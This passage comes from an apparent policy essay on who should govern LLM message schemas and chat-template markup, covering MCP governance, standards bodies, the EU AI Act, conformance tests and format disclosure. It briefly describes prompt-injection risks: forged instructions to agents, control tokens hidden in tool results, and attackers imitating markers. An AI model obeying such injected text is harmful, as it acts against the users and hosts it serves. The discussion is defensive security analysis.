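MCP gives governance positions to individuals rather than companies. According to the proposal that introduced this structure, the aim is to prevent any single organization from capturing the project. Yet both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic. So does Paul Carleton, one of the six other Core Maintainers, who also include Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Clare Liguori of AWS. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose new governance rules, so the other Core Maintainers can't vote to remove the Lead Maintainers' veto unless a Lead Maintainer proposes it.

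This concentration of power has not stopped competitors from taking part. In January 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly released MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display interactive pages inside a conversation. According to Nalley, the move to neutral governance made the collaboration possible. Both companies also wanted the feature, which may have helped. A rule that required one of them to change how it ranks instructions would be a harder test of that governance.

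#### How MCP handled security

MCP lets applications connect to servers they have never dealt with before, which helped make it popular but also caused its main security problem. Normally, a developer who wants an application to use someone's calendar first registers the application with the calendar service. When an application connects to an unfamiliar server through MCP, nobody has made that initial check. Carleton explained at a conference in October 2025 that attackers could exploit this to trick users into granting access.

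The maintainers responded with several changes to authorization, the part of the protocol that controls what an application may access. Delimarsky, who became Lead Maintainer in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026), added resource indicators. When an application requests an access token (a temporary credential), it names the server it wants to use, and the token is meant to work only there. If a malicious weather server receives a token and tries to use it at the user's bank, the bank should reject it.

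MCP also has people and procedures for this work. Delimarsky co-leads a Security Interest Group, and a copy of the project's communication rules hosted on Glama describes a private way to report flaws in the protocol. Working groups must publish meeting notes within 48 hours and explain why they close a proposal, and the proposal's author can appeal to the Core Maintainers. In the gateway example, the researcher would know where to send the report and how to challenge a rejection.

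However, much of this came after many people had started using the protocol. In February 2026, 15 months after MCP's release, Nalley still listed conformance testing among the proposed solutions to its authorization problems. A new version of the specification also doesn't fix the thousands of servers written for an older one, because each operator has to install an update and some never will.

Like other limits on tools, authorization can't stop an agent with legitimate access to a bank account from obeying a forged instruction to pay someone. So although MCP is a useful precedent for how to organize security work, it offers little evidence that a committee can solve prompt injection.

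Its timing is a warning for Open Responses, which doesn't yet rank roles. Adding a ranking now would affect fairly few servers, but in two years it might break many applications that depend on unranked roles. Markup would be even harder to fix, because changing it requires retraining models.

### Formal standards bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, could give a schema more legitimacy than a vendor or an industry foundation could. People take part as individuals, membership is free, and groups decide by rough consensus rather than by vote. The IETF requires its published specifications to discuss security considerations, while the Open Responses specification has no security section. The IETF doesn't certify products, so someone else would still have to run the tests.

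An industry project can also use IETF standards without moving its own work to the IETF. MCP, for example, takes its resource indicators from RFC 8707, an IETF document, so its maintainers did not have to invent their own protection for access tokens.

At least one draft submitted to the IETF, *Multi-Provider Inference API*, addresses access to models from several providers. It covers the API, not the control tokens inside a model. Anyone can submit a draft, so its existence does not mean the IETF supports it.

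The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops web standards and reviews them for privacy, security and accessibility. It also hosts a community group on agent protocols, although reports from such groups are not W3C standards. Browser makers share a large public test suite for web standards, and conversation formats lack a similar resource. The W3C could reasonably govern a schema that browsers use directly, but most model requests come from applications and servers.

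ISO and IEC, the international standards organizations, work through national bodies. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. An auditor could use it to ask whether a company tests its chat templates, but it doesn't define what a template should contain.

Formal standards often take years, a serious drawback while vendors are still changing how models reason and use tools. A body that started standardizing ChatML in 2023 might have finished after most vendors had moved on to other formats. The schema could go to a formal body later, once its main features are stable and several companies have implemented them independently.

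### Governments

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies. NIST might help conversation formats most by developing measurements, for instance a public test of whether a server preserves the difference between a tool result and a user's message. Such a test would not depend on one vendor's schema.

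The European Union can do more because its AI Act is binding. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to support the Act, and a company that follows the approved ones is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The requests for these standards cover topics such as risk management, record keeping and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, but they let model makers choose their own control tokens.

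The Act also comes close to requiring disclosure of formats. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them information about the "format of inputs and outputs". A provider could argue that documenting its message schema is enough, but a regulator could also ask how the model receives each role, because a company can't assess the risk of its product without knowing whether its safety instructions remain separate from the user's text. The Act exempts many open-source models from this duty, but makers of open-weight models usually publish their templates anyway, so the exemption matters less than how "format" is interpreted for closed models.

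Governments are poorly placed to write the specification itself. A legislature can't revise a definition every time a model gains a new kind of output, and countries might choose incompatible formats.

### Speed and legitimacy

Open Responses published two versions in its first 14 weeks, before it joined the foundation. A small group can work quickly, and sometimes it has to. If attackers are using a flaw, a six-month consultation would leave users exposed until it ended.

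Most changes to a schema don't need much consultation. A new field for image size affects developers who use images, and they can judge whether it works. A change to the ranking of roles needs more consultation because it determines whose instructions a model follows. If the committee ranked developers above hosts, a hosting company could no longer rely on the system message to enforce its rules. If it gave every tool result the user's authority, anyone who could edit a web page the user's agent reads would gain power over that agent.

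The committee could approve ordinary fields by its usual vote, but require a public comment period and an outside security review for changes to roles, tool permissions or the removal of old messages. The MCP project requires at least five days of comment before changing its governance rules. That is too short for an evaluator to test several models, so a month or more would be better for changes to authority. Urgent fixes could take effect immediately, but expire unless the committee confirmed them after the same review.

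### Voluntary and required conformance

A company can call its API compliant with Open Responses if the API implements the specification, with or without extra features, and nobody has to verify the claim. The project offers 17 automated tests, but they leave out some of the specification's most important safety rules. Servers must block calls to any tool outside the "allowed_tools" list, but no test covers this, so a server could pass all 17 and still let an agent send an email that the application had prohibited. The tests also don't check that a server rejects an overlong request when the developer has forbidden it to delete text.

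Willison (2026) wants a comprehensive set of tests that works with any programming language. For safety, it should include at least a tool call the server must block, a system message it must not drop, and a tool result containing a control token it must treat as ordinary text. Server tests alone can't show whether a model obeys the system message. That requires repeated trials with each model, because a model's answers are partly random.

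Making today's tests compulsory would do harm, because customers might take a pass as evidence of security. With better tests, the foundation could use the trademark to encourage conformance. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation, does this with Kubernetes, software for running applications across many computers. A vendor has to pass its tests before calling a product Certified Kubernetes. Companies can still sell incompatible products, but customers can tell which products are certified.

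Large customers could also require a passing result in their contracts. Legal requirements make more sense where a lost instruction could injure someone, such as when an agent helps a hospital order medicines. A hobbyist running a model at home shouldn't need a certificate.

### Leaving markup to model makers

One argument for letting model makers choose their own token markup, while requiring them to disclose it, is that changing the markup means retraining the model. The maker pays for that training and can test whether it weakened the model's refusals, while a committee that ordered the change could do neither.

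Letting developers choose their own markup also leaves room for new designs such as Harmony's channels and ASIDE. Most of the failures that outsiders could avoid come from missing information: an operator uses the wrong template, a tokenizer doesn't protect every control token, or an evaluator doesn't know that the template added a system prompt. Disclosing the format addresses each of these without requiring models to share the same markers.

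For an open-weight model, the maker should publish:

- every control token and its number in the vocabulary;
- a signed official template, with a list of the text it adds or removes;
- how the model receives each role, including any roles that the template merges;
- several sample conversations with the exact token sequences they should produce;
- a dated record of changes.

The sample conversations would be especially useful because an operator could send them through a serving engine and compare the numbers. This would catch a missing generation prompt or a duplicated start token before customers used the model. It would also settle arguments about whether an engine or a template was wrong. The maker would have little extra work to do, since it needs the same information to train and test the model.

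A stronger objection applies to closed models, because publishing their exact markers could help attackers write better imitations. Secrecy is a weak defense, but it may slow some attackers down.

Hosted models should have different disclosure requirements. Their customers never write control tokens, so they don't need to know what the tokens are. They do need to know whether the server merges two roles, what text the vendor adds, when the server deletes reasoning or old messages, and when any of this changes. Vendors could publish that information and show the exact markup only to independent evaluators who agree to keep it confidential. The evaluators could then check the public description against what the model receives.

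Hugging Face could require the full disclosure for templates it labels as official, and Open Responses could require servers to report how they handle each role. Regulators could ask closed vendors for the same information under existing duties, such as those in the AI Act. All three could do this without choosing which start-of-turn marker models use.

Disclosing a format does not oblige its maker to fix a bad design. Any developer could see from Gemma 3's template that the model had no system role, but Google did not add one until Gemma 4.
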